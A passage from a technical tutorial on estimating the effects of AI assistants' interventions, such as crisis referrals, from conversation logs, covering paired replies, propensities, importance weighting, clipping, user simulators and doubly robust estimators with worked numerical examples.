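$$\tau_{\text{pair}}=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid V=1,V^N=0]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid V=0,V^N=1].$$

In the running example, two drafts differ with probability $2e(x)(1-e(x))$, which is 0.48 for high-risk conversations and 0.002 for ordinary ones. About 960 high-risk pairs and 196 ordinary pairs would differ, giving

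$$\tau_{\text{pair}}=\frac{960\times10+196\times(-2)}{1{,}156}\approx+8.0\ \text{points}.$$

This estimate compares always showing the intervention when two drafts differ with never showing it. It uses the same weights as the regression that adjusted for risk class, which also gave about +8, and is not an average over all conversations or over those where the assistant intervened. Replacing the coin with a rule that always shows the intervention would resolve about 46 more problems in 100,000 conversations. The estimate covers interventions as the assistant writes them, whatever their length and tone.

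The analyst has to drop the pairs that agree. They make up almost 99% of pairs in the example, and averaging them in as zeros would shrink the estimate from 8.0 points to 0.09.

#### Why hidden traits drop out

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a wound, which the assistant sees but the company removes from the log. The photograph makes an intervention more likely and a good outcome less likely, so comparing conversations with similar text would be misleading. But both drafts were responses to the same photograph, and the coin did not depend on it. In a linear model of the outcome, the severity of the wound adds the same amount under either draft, so it cancels in the difference between their outcomes. Hidden traits still influence which conversations produce differing drafts, and therefore which users the average describes, but they don't bias the average.

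The coin can be biased if the analyst knows the odds and weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability of the reply shown. The analyst can also draw the second reply later from the same model in the same full context, since each of the two replies was equally likely to have been the one shown. The second reply must be another random draw, not a runner-up that the system picked by a fixed rule. A later draw also requires the photograph, so an outside analyst with a censored log cannot make one.

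A worked example with invented loan appeals illustrates the advantage. A language model writes the appeals, a recommender selects the two that best match each reader's tastes, and the reader sees one of the two at random. The goal is to estimate how an appeal's concreteness affects funding. Readers who like concrete appeals also fund more loans in general, so the more closely the recommender matches appeals to taste, the more a simple regression on the appeals shown overstates the benefit of concreteness. Adjusting for recorded taste removes this error, but an error remains if the recommender also selects appeals based on an unrecorded trait that affects funding. The comparison within pairs gives the right answer in both cases. These results are calculated from assumed equations, so they check the method's logic but not how well it would work on real conversations.

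The unseen reply also allows a *placebo test*. Because the user never saw this reply, it cannot affect the outcome. If its features still predict the outcome after the analyst accounts for the features of the reply shown, then the system was choosing replies based on something that also affects the outcome.

### When the assistant always does the same thing

Comparing pairs cannot measure the effect in a conversation where all the sampled replies contain an intervention or none do. If none of 100 replies contains one, the propensity may be zero or as high as 3%. A common remedy is to drop conversations whose propensity is outside some range, such as 5% to 95%. This keeps the estimate stable but changes the estimand. In the example, the analyst would drop all 98,000 ordinary conversations, report an effect of +10 points, and miss the slight harm elsewhere.

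Some systems intervene according to a fixed rule. If an assistant adds a crisis line whenever a message contains a certain phrase, and never otherwise, the propensity is 1 for messages with the phrase and 0 for the rest. Overlap then fails, even if the analyst knows these propensities exactly. If the rule instead acts when a risk score passes a threshold, the analyst can compare conversations just above the threshold with those just below, assuming that outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with the score. This comparison estimates the effect only for borderline cases, and that effect may differ a lot from the effect for people in the greatest danger. Away from the threshold, the log alone can at best put bounds on the effect.

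A language model at temperature zero always picks the most probable next token, so in principle it gives the same reply every time. But Larsen found that 5–12% of requests, depending on the model, received different labels across five runs at temperature zero. Some of this variation came from small hardware rounding differences, and some came from the labelling model, which sometimes judged the same text differently. Treating this variation as a randomised experiment would be rash, because nobody designed it or knows its probabilities.

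According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default, so developers who use these models can't remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. This helps an analyst who wants to estimate propensities, although the assistant may still make the same decision every time.

### Changes to the model, the prompt or the filter

The propensity depends on the whole system that produced the reply. Suppose the company in the example updated its assistant halfway through the log, and the old version intervened in 20% of high-risk conversations and the new one in 60%. The overall rate in the log would still be 40%. Running the new version on every saved conversation would give an estimate of 60% throughout, three times the correct figure for the first half. A classifier that ignored the date would give 40% throughout. If users' problems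 also became harder or easier between the two halves, either estimate would leave the comparison confounded by time.

The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, also matters. When Landesberg and Narayan changed it but kept the same model, the effective sample size for whole replies fell to 0.6%, compared with 26% when the prompt stayed the same. The probability of an intervention may well change less than the probability of exact wordings, but a new line telling the assistant to be careful with medical questions could change it a lot.

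Safety filters outside the model are easy to forget. In the earlier example, a trigger fired a quarter of the time, and the model gave a referral in a fifth of its other replies. Running the model without the trigger would give a propensity of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

Even with good records, an analyst may later be unable to rerun a system. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5.1, including the version dated 13 November 2025, on 1 April 2027. Interfaces also change between models. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-6.2 alters how one of the company's interfaces handles top-level instructions and how it preserves the model's reasoning when a developer edits the earlier part of a conversation. An analyst who rebuilds an old conversation therefore has to check that the model receives the same input as it did originally. It is safer to generate and store a few extra replies while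 the original system is still running.

### Checking calibration when interventions are rare

Propensities are *calibrated* if the assistant intervened in about 40% of the conversations where its estimated probability of intervening was 40%, and likewise for other values. Checking calibration can reveal that the system was reconstructed incorrectly, because the logged reply should look like one more sample from the rerun system.

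With few draws per conversation, however, chance alone can make a perfect reconstruction look wrong when conversations are sorted by their estimates. If an analyst draws 100 replies for each of the 98,000 ordinary conversations from an exact copy of the assistant, about 88,700 conversations will have an estimate of zero, yet the log will contain about 89 interventions among them. About 8,900 others will have an estimate of 1%, which implies 89 interventions, but the log will contain only about nine.

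Grouping conversations by something that does not depend on the draws, such as the risk class, avoids the problem. About 9,800 of the 9.8 million new replies to ordinary conversations would be interventions. This rate of 0.1% is consistent with the 98 interventions in the log.

This check can miss sizable errors because the log has so few interventions in ordinary conversations. If the analyst expects 98, chance could explain any count from about 79 to 117, so the check can only reveal errors larger than about a fifth. If the analyst splits these conversations into ten equal groups, each has about ten expected interventions, and chance could explain any count from 4 to 16. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a classifier that predicts no intervention in any ordinary conversation is right 99.9% of the time.

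Propensity estimates can be calibrated and still be the wrong ones to use. A classifier that assigns 0.9% to every conversation is perfectly calibrated, because the assistant intervened in 0.9% of them, but weighting by its estimates would reproduce the raw gap of 35 points. Checking calibration within each risk class would reveal this problem, but it would not detect a classifier that assigns 40% to every high-risk conversation when the assistant always intervened after a certain phrase and never otherwise.

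## Importance weighting in one turn and over many

Once an analyst has propensities, logged conversations can stand in for those that another policy would have produced. If the assistant intervenes in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, each ordinary conversation with an intervention has to represent a thousand ordinary conversations under a policy of always intervening. This multiplier is the *importance weight*, the probability of the logged action under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy:

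$$w=\frac{\pi(A\mid X)}{\pi_0(A\mid X)}.$$

If conversation $i$ has weight $w_i$ and outcome $Y_i$, the *inverse-propensity estimator* multiplies the two and averages over all $n$ conversations in the log:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iY_i.$$

To see why this works, consider only conversations with the same recorded $x$. The logging policy takes action $a$ in a share $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ of them, and the weight cancels that share:

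$$\mathbb{E}[wY\mid X=x]=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a,X=x]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x].$$

The equation depends on all three conditions for using a log. Overlap ensures that the log can contain every action the target policy might take. Consistency lets us replace $Y$ with $Y(a)$ when the action was $a$. Without hidden confounding, the conversations with a given $x$ that received $a$ have the same average $Y(a)$ as all conversations with that $x$. Averaging the right-hand side over $x$ gives $V(\pi)$, so the estimator is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many logs.

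The derivation doesn't require knowing how outcomes depend on what people wrote. Dudík and colleagues consider this an advantage in advertising and web search, where a company usually understands its own past policy better than it can predict its users' responses. The same is probably true of AI assistants. But an estimator that is right on average can still be far off in any one log.

### Two policies, one log

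Take the policy of intervening in every conversation. Conversations without an intervention get a weight of zero, which leaves 898 of the 100,000. The 800 high-risk ones have a weight of $1/0.4=2.5$ each, and the 98 ordinary ones have a weight of $1/0.001=1{,}000$ each. The estimated resolution rate is

$$\frac{400\times2.5+86\times1{,}000}{100{,}000}=87.0\%,$$

which is close to the true 87.24%. However, 98 conversations carry 98% of the weight. If one of them had ended differently, the estimate would have moved by a whole percentage point.

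For this policy and a yes-or-no outcome, the variance of the estimator is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)=\frac1n\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\Pr(Y(1)=1\mid X)}{e(X)}\right]-V^2\right).$$

High-risk conversations contribute $0.02\times0.5/0.4=0.025$ to the expectation, and ordinary ones contribute $0.98\times0.88/0.001=862.4$. The standard error is 9.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 105%. The true effect of intervening in every conversation instead of none is −1.8 points, far too small to detect with an interval that wide.

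The same log is much more informative about the policy of intervening in every high-risk conversation and no other. The 800 high-risk conversations with an intervention keep their weight of 2.5, and the 97,902 ordinary conversations without one have a weight of 1.001. The estimate is 89.20%, a gain of 0.12 points over the log's 89.08%, and the standard error of that gain is about 0.04 points. Importance weighting works well here because the target policy mostly matches what the assistant already did.

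### Dividing by the total weight

Much of the 9.3-point standard error comes from chance variation in how many ordinary conversations receive an intervention, which has nothing to do with whether interventions help. That number typically varies by about ten in either direction from 98. If another log had 108 such conversations and users resolved 95 of them, the estimate would rise to 96%, although the success rate in ordinary conversations would hardly have changed. In about 9% of logs like this one, the estimated resolution rate would exceed 100%.

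*Self-normalisation* removes this source of error by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of conversations:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Dividing by the total weight makes the estimate a weighted average of recorded outcomes, so it always lies between 0% and 100%. In the log with 108 ordinary interventions, the total weight is 110,000 and the estimate is 87.3%. The original log has a total weight of exactly 100,000, so its estimate stays at 87.0%, but its standard error drops to about 3.2 points.

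Self-normalisation also gives the same standard error, 3.2 points, whether an analyst counts resolved or unresolved problems. With the original estimator, the standard error is 9.3 points for resolved problems and 3.4 for unresolved ones, even though the two rates add up to 100%.

Self-normalisation introduces some bias, which can be serious in a small log. Suppose the log had only 1,000 conversations, 20 of them high-risk. There would be a 37% chance that none of the 980 ordinary conversations received an intervention. All the weight would then fall on about eight high-risk conversations, and the self-normalised estimate would be around 50%. The original estimator would be even less accurate in that log, giving about 1%, but very high estimates in other logs would balance the very low ones. The bias of the self-normalised estimator shrinks as the log grows, and it is negligible with 98 ordinary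 interventions.

### How many conversations the weights are worth

A standard warning sign for uneven weights is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* credits to work by Kong in the early 1990s:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single conversation has nearly all the weight. For the policy of always intervening, it is $100{,}000^2/98{,}005{,}000$, or about 102. For the policy of intervening only in high-risk conversations, it is about 97,000.

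The effective sample size of 102 is a good guide to the precision of the self-normalised estimate. If the assistant had always intervened in a random sample of 102 conversations, the standard error would have been 3.3 points. The figure overstates the precision of the estimate without self-normalisation, whose standard error of 9.3 points corresponds to only about 13 conversations. Because the effective sample size depends only on the weights, it cannot be used to detect wrong propensities, hidden confounding or a kind of conversation that never appears in the log.

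### Capping the largest weights

Analysts often limit the influence of extreme weights by *clipping*, which replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap itself. Dudík and colleagues describe an equivalent step for policies that always take one action, which is to put a floor under the estimated propensities. A floor of 2%, for example, keeps every weight at or below 50. Clipping reduces variance but gives too little weight to the conversations it affects, and in the running example those are the ones that matter most:

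| Cap on weights | Estimate without self-normalisation | Self-normalised estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 87.0% | 102 |
| 500 | 44.0% | 86.3% | 106 |
| 50 | 5.3% | 76.8% | 190 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 62.4% | 600 |

With a cap of 50, the total weight falls from 100,000 to 6,900. Without self-normalisation, the estimate is therefore an implausible 5.3%, with a standard error of only half a point. Self-normalisation makes the result look plausible, but high-risk conversations now carry 29% of the weight although they make up 2% of the log. The standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.5 points, but the estimate now has a bias of about 10 points. Since about 89% of problems would be resolved without any interventions, an analyst would conclude that intervening everywhere lowers the resolution rate by about 12 points, when the true reduction is less than 2.

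The effective sample size rises as the estimate gets worse, so a high value doesn't rule out this error. Landesberg and Narayan found something similar in real replies from language models. Making the weights more even raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the resulting estimates picked the better of two systems only 47% of the time, about the same as chance. They attribute this to the logging policy, which had rarely produced the kinds of replies typical of the systems being evaluated.

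The share of weights that clipping affects can be just as misleading. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, used self-normalised weights with a cap of 50 to evaluate rules for when an AI health coach should use tools such as web search. They report that the cap affected at most 0.29% of weights and take this as a sign that extreme weights were not a problem. That may be true of their data, but in the running example a cap of 50 affects only 0.1% of conversations and removes 93% of the total weight. It is safer to report how much weight clipping removed and how the estimate changes with the cap.

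Clipping biases the estimate least when the conversations whose weights are clipped carry little of the total weight, or when their outcomes resemble those of the rest. Neither condition holds when ordinary conversations make up nearly all of the log but rarely contain interventions.

### Several chances to intervene

Suppose now that an assistant has five chances to intervene in each conversation and takes each one with a probability of 2%, whatever has happened before. Let $H_t$ be the history before decision $t$ and $A_t$ the action. A policy that changes all five decisions calls for a *trajectory weight*, the product of the five ratios:

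$$w_{1:5}=\prod_{t=1}^{5}\frac{\pi(A_t\mid H_t)}{\pi_0(A_t\mid H_t)}.$$

This product contains only the assistant's probabilities. The users' probabilities cancel because, given the same history and reply, the user's next message is equally likely under either policy. The conditions for using a log must now hold at every decision.

For a policy that always intervenes, a conversation with five interventions has a weight of $50^5$, or about 312 million, and every other conversation has a weight of zero. In a log of 100,000 conversations, the chance that at least one matches the policy is about 0.03%. The estimate without self-normalisation will therefore almost certainly be 0%, but if one conversation matches and its problem is resolved, the estimate will be 312,500%. The estimator is still unbiased, because these values average out to the right answer over an enormous number of logs, but it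 is of no practical use. Self-normalisation does not help, because the estimate is then zero divided by zero if no conversation matches, and the outcome of a single conversation if one does.

A policy that never intervenes is easy to evaluate from the same log. About 90% of conversations contain no intervention, and each has a weight of $(1/0.98)^5$, about 1.1. A log with rare interventions can therefore provide a very precise estimate of what would happen if the company switched them off, but almost no information about what would happen if the assistant always used them.

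Policies between these extremes vary a great deal in difficulty:

| Chance of intervening at each decision under the target policy | Largest possible weight | Approximate effective sample size from 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 90,400 |
| 4% | 32 | 90,400 |
| 10% | 3,125 | 24,300 |
| 20% | 100,000 | 760 |
| 50% | 9.8 million | less than 1 |
| 100% | 312 million | less than 1 |

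The log could support doubling the rate of interventions but not making them routine. A company might do better to increase the rate in steps and collect a new log after each.

#### Weighting each outcome only by earlier decisions

Some outcomes arrive during the conversation, such as a rating after each reply. A decision at the fourth point cannot affect a rating given after the first, so its ratio only adds noise to the weight of that rating. *Per-decision weights* leave out such ratios. If $R_t$ is the outcome recorded after decision $t$, the estimate of the total is

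$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{i,1:t}\,R_{i,t},$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions and $w_{i,1:t}$ includes only the ratios up to decision $t$. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the self-normalised version, which divides by the average weight at each step, as the most practical estimator of this family.

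For the policy of always intervening, the first rating has a weight of 50 in the about 2,000 conversations where the assistant intervened at the first opportunity. The second has a weight of 2,500 in about 40 conversations, and the third a weight of 125,000 in fewer than one. The log can therefore be used to estimate how people respond to one intervention and, very roughly, to two in a row. Per-decision weights do not help if the only outcome is whether the problem was resolved in the end, because all five decisions come before that outcome.

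Another approach treats every turn as a separate decision, which keeps the weights small. Ozolcer and Bae do this and say explicitly that they do not claim an unbiased value for whole conversations. They estimate how a different choice would affect the current turn, given the histories the existing coach produced. Tang and colleagues object to treating turns as independent samples because interventions usually change what comes later. For example, if a health coach used a tool at every turn, its users might be more impatient by the tenth turn than any user in the log. Turn-by-turn weighting is better suited to estimating the effect of adding a single warning than the effect of warning people throughout a conversation.

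The health coach results also show how weak such evidence can be. The estimated combined score was 0.304 for always using a tool and 0.044 for never using one, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Always using a tool appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. There were only seven users in four categories, so this finding does little more than justify collecting more data.

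### The curse of horizon

Because the ratios multiply, the variance of trajectory weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, or horizon. Liu, Tang and colleagues named this problem the *curse of horizon* in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). They note that self-normalisation often reduces the variance but generally cannot prevent the exponential growth.

In the example with a 2% logging rate, a target rate of 20% multiplies the average squared weight by about 2.65 at each decision. The effective sample size is about 760 after five decisions and about 6 after ten. The log would need to be more than a hundred times larger to make up for the five extra decisions.

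The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to compare how often the two policies reach each *state*, a description of the situation just before a decision, instead of comparing whole sequences of actions. Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The weight for an action $a$ taken in that state is then

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{\pi_0}(s)}\times\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)},$$

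which contains a single action ratio however long the process lasts. They illustrate the idea with states arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise and the other usually moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Their trajectories look very different, but in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the first ratio is 1. If the probability of the usual direction is 0.9, the largest weight is 9, whereas a trajectory weight over ten moves could reach $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

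*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) adapts the approach to processes with a fixed number of steps. Its *marginalised* weights use the share of trajectories in each state at each step. The method starts from the first state, which has the same distribution under both policies, then uses one-step weights to estimate the distribution of states at each later step under the target policy. The bound on the average squared error grows with at most the cube of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

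In exchange, an analyst must assume that the recorded state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next (the *Markov property*). The logging policy must also have reached every state that the target policy would reach, and the log must contain enough visits to each state to estimate how common it is. A complete conversation history satisfies the Markov property, but almost no two long histories are the same, so the log contains too few visits to each. Xie and colleagues point out that, in general, no estimator can avoid the exponential growth when the state is the whole history.

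An analyst of conversations would therefore have to summarise each history, perhaps by the user's level of risk and whether the user still seems willing to talk. In the example with five decisions, the analyst could then estimate the effect of intervening at each decision from about 2,000 conversations, which is plenty. But only about 380 of the 100,000 conversations contain more than one intervention, and almost certainly none contains five. The estimate for a policy of always intervening would rest on the assumption that a fifth warning works just like a first one on a user in the same state, which is wrong if warnings annoy people more each time. Adding the number of previous warnings to the state would remove the need for this assumption, but the log almost certainly contains no conversation with four previous warnings.

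### A precedent from intensive care

Medical researchers met these problems in hospital records before anyone had logs of AI assistants. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, physicians chose how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each had five dose levels, which made 25 possible treatments. The researchers used an algorithm to learn a treatment policy from 80% of the patients, then used the remaining 3,855 to estimate how well it would do.

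On average, only 25 of those 3,855 patients had a weight above zero. The learned policy always chose one treatment in each state, so a single disagreement with the physicians removed a patient from the estimate. The remaining patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances to disagree. Gottesman and colleagues call the number of patients with non-zero weights the effective sample size. The formula above would give at most 25, and less if the weights were uneven.

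Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common treatment in each state matched only 167 patients. An AI assistant that rarely intervenes is easier to study in this respect, because in most conversations it only carries on as usual. But the result suggests that matches would be scarce for assistants that choose among many kinds of help at every turn.

Without self-normalisation, the estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Gottesman and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the self-normalised estimates too, although those looked more realistic. In one set of self-normalised estimates, the best policy appeared to be never treating anyone. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that policy's estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. Weighting can correct for such a difference only if the records include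 some very ill patients who went untreated. The small log of 1,000 conversations has the same weakness when none of its ordinary conversations received an intervention.

The choice of state also mattered. When the researchers summarised patients' measurements by sorting them into 100 clusters, rerunning the clustering from a different random start produced a policy that agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. This experiment concerned learning a policy rather than evaluating one, but estimates that use marginalised weights may be similarly sensitive to how conversations are reduced to a few categories.

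Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights and studying policies that stay close to existing practice. They also suggest evaluating policies that assign some probability to each of several treatments, because more patients then count towards the estimate.

### Weights for whole replies

With language models, the weights can be far more extreme than in medicine if an analyst weights exact wordings instead of the decision to intervene. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's first-turn and second-turn policies on competition mathematics problems. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a whole response averaged about 142, or a factor of roughly $10^{62}$. The average per token was only 0.13, a difference of about 14%.

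Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested importance weighting on AI agents that carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. They tried to rank versions of an agent, some of which took random actions more often than others, using only logs from a different agent. The trajectory weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Without self-normalisation, the estimated ranking was often close to the reverse of the true one.

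With self-normalisation, nearly all the weight fell on a single trajectory. The estimated ranking still had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the true ranking in three of the six comparisons, but the researchers traced these high correlations to ties that arose when the computer rounded extremely small weights to zero.

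## Outcome models and doubly robust estimators

Importance weighting uses only outcomes that the log contains. Another approach is to learn from the log what usually follows each action, then predict the outcomes it lacks. An *outcome model* does this by predicting the outcome from the conversation so far and the action taken. Write $\hat m(x,a)$ for its prediction and $m(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x]$ for the true average. To estimate the value of a target policy, the analyst averages the predictions over the conversations in the log, weighting each action by how often the policy would take it:

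$$\hat V_{\text{OM}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat m(X_i,\pi),\qquad \hat m(x,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\hat m(x,a).$$

Dudík, Langford and Li call this the direct method in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). It needs no propensities and never divides by a small number, so its estimates usually vary much less between logs than weighted estimates do.

In the running example, the simplest outcome model uses the recorded resolution rate for each combination of risk class and action as its prediction. For the policy of always intervening, it gives $0.02\times50\%+0.98\times87.8\%=87.0\%$, the same as weighting. Its standard error of 3.2 points is also the same as with self-normalised weights, because both estimates rely on the same 98 ordinary conversations with an intervention.

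Real conversations differ in too many ways for such a table, so an outcome model has to assume some pattern. The regression that gave an effect of about +8 points assumes that the intervention changes the resolution rate by the same amount for all conversations. It predicts that 98% of ordinary problems would be resolved with an intervention, when the true figure is 88%. It also estimates the value of always intervening at 97%, which is almost 10 points too high even though the standard error is only about 2 points.

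The regression goes wrong because 800 of the 898 interventions it was fitted to were in high-risk conversations, which make up 2% of the conversations the policy would affect. Dudík and colleagues warn that analysts usually fit the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly in cases that matter little for evaluating that policy. Jiang and Li add that the resulting bias is generally hard to quantify from the data, so they consider estimates that rely on regression alone untrustworthy.

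### Simulated users

For text, the outcome model can be a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. The analyst makes two copies of a logged conversation, has the assistant give a warning in one but not the other, and has the simulator continue both. This produces a simulated $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the same conversation. Their accuracy depends on how closely the simulator behaves like a real user.

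*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

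Simulators also rated conversations involving real people inaccurately. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. The researchers then gave a simulator a prompt describing how real customers behave. Some of the simulator's behavior became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tested.

A 14-point error in the success rate cancels out of an estimated effect only if the error is the same with and without the intervention. That seems unlikely for warnings and referrals, because a simulator that rarely pushes back will probably accept a referral that many people would ignore. Zhou and colleagues did not test interventions of this kind, so the size of the error is unknown.

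A more basic problem is that the intervention can change who the simulated user is. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator told to play a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may infer that the man is a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or that he is less active if the coach speaks generally. The same description can therefore produce different simulated people in the two conversations, so a difference in satisfaction might not be an effect of the coaching.

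Suppose a simulator has learned the invented log's patterns perfectly but is not given the user's risk class. Since 89% of interventions in the log were in high-risk conversations, the simulator will usually produce a high-risk user after an intervention and almost always an ordinary one otherwise. It will resolve 54% of problems with an intervention and 89% without. An analyst who assigns the simulated interventions at random will therefore still get the raw gap of 35 points.

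Lin and colleagues detect such drift by asking simulated users about things the intervention could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these *negative control outcomes*. In one experiment an AI agent either praised or criticised a book or film, and in another a leading statement came before a survey question. Most of the models tested gave noticeably different answers to the control questions depending on the version they were given.

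Describing the user in more detail reduced the drift in many cases, provided both versions used the same description. Facts closely related to the intervention and outcome worked best, but adding region, income, education and marital status made the drift worse at first for several models in the survey experiment. For a crisis referral, the description would need to cover the user's state of mind before the referral, which is also what an analyst of the log would most want to know.

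Simulators can also reflect the behaviour of the assistant in their training conversations. Developers often train them to play a type of user, such as an easily frustrated one, using labels that an annotator assigned after reading the whole conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unhelpful assistant may have caused the frustration. In its worked example, users buy one product 80% of the time when an agent recommends it and another 20% of the time. The old agent recommended both equally often, so half of its conversations are labelled "buys". A simulator given labels in that proportion will still buy half the time from a new agent that always recommends the first product, although real users would buy 80% of the time.

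The distortion grew with the length of the conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them on four others. With labels from whole conversations, the variance in how much simulated users wrote was 1.8 times the human variance after two turns and 7.2 times after six or more. The variance stayed within about 7% of the human level when the simulator instead predicted the user's state at each turn from the conversation so far and was also given the assistant's instructions.

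### World models

When an AI agent works with software rather than a person, the outcome model is a *world model*, which predicts how a website or other environment will respond to each action. In the study where importance weights spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude, Liu and colleagues built a world model from the logs of agents other than the one being evaluated. The evaluated agent chooses an action, the world model generates a compressed version of what it would see next, and these steps repeat until the task ends. A separate part of the model predicts the reward.

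Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings across six comparisons, against −0.15 for a doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for weighting without self-normalisation. A simpler outcome model had a correlation of zero in five of them, because its estimate did not depend on what the new agent would do.

The result is encouraging for ranking agents, but each comparison included only five or ten policies, mostly one agent with different amounts of random behaviour mixed in. For one comparison, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. A correct ranking also gives little information about the size of an effect. If a world model's estimates were all 10 points too high, it would still rank the policies perfectly, but nobody could use an individual estimate to judge whether a policy met a required success rate.

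### Correcting the predictions with the log

A *doubly robust estimator* starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses importance weighting to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\hat m(X_i,\pi)+w_i\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i,A_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the model's prediction of the average outcome under the target policy. The difference in round brackets is the model's error on the logged outcome. The weight $w_i$ scales that error to account for all the similar conversations the logged one represents. In their 2014 paper, Dudík and colleagues note that this formula includes both simpler methods as special cases. It reduces to importance weighting if the model always predicts zero, and to the outcome model alone if the weights are zero.

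The regression that assumed a constant effect estimated the value of always intervening at 97.0%. It predicted that 98.0% of the ordinary problems with an intervention would be resolved, but in the log 86 of the 98 were resolved, or 87.8%. The correction gives each of those conversations a weight of 1,000, which lowers the estimate by 10.0 points. The high-risk conversations raise it by a few hundredths of a point. The corrected estimate is 87.0%, close to the true 87.24%.

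The correction also adds less variance than weighting the outcomes themselves, because the weights multiply prediction errors, which are usually smaller. If the analyst had fixed the regression's predictions in advance, the standard error would be 3.4 points, compared with 9.3 for weighting without self-normalisation. Even a perfect outcome model would only reduce the standard error to 3.2, because whether each of those 98 users resolved their problem depends partly on chance. The effect of −1.8 points would still be too small to distinguish from zero.

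Dudík, Langford and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on nine public classification datasets, where the outcome of every action is known. For each item, they hid the outcomes of all but one randomly chosen action. They then estimated the value of a policy, and repeated the process 500 times. The outcome model alone was clearly biased, while weighting and the doubly robust estimator were not, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighting estimates. The conditions were favourable because the propensities were known exactly and no action had a probability below 1 in 26. In the running example, the assistant intervenes in ordinary conversations at about a fortieth of that rate.

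### The product of two errors

The name "doubly robust" refers to having two chances to be right. To see how this works, take the policy of always intervening and conversations with the same $x$. Let $e$ be the true propensity and $\hat e$ the estimate, and write $m$ and $\hat m$ for the true and predicted averages with an intervention. The assistant intervenes in a share $e$ of these conversations, and each of those has a weight of $1/\hat e$. On average the estimator therefore gives

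$$\hat m+\frac{e}{\hat e}\,(m-\hat m).$$

Subtracting the true value $m$ leaves the bias:

$$\hat m-m+\frac{e}{\hat e}\,(m-\hat m)=\left(\frac{e}{\hat e}-1\right)(m-\hat m).$$

The overall bias is the average of this product over all conversations. It is zero if either the propensities or the outcome model is right, no matter how wrong the other is. Dudík, Langford and Li derived this expression for the bias without assuming that either was correct, which matters because in practice both are usually somewhat wrong.

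When both errors are small, their product is smaller still. If the propensity is 10% too high and the outcome model is 3 points off, the bias is less than a third of a point. With rare interventions, however, the first factor need not be small. Suppose the outcome model predicts that 91% of ordinary problems would be resolved with an intervention instead of 88%, and is right about high-risk ones. The table shows what each method would give on average over many logs, when the true value is 87.2%:

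| Estimated propensity in ordinary conversations (true value 0.001) | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 90.2% | 44.1% | 88.7% |
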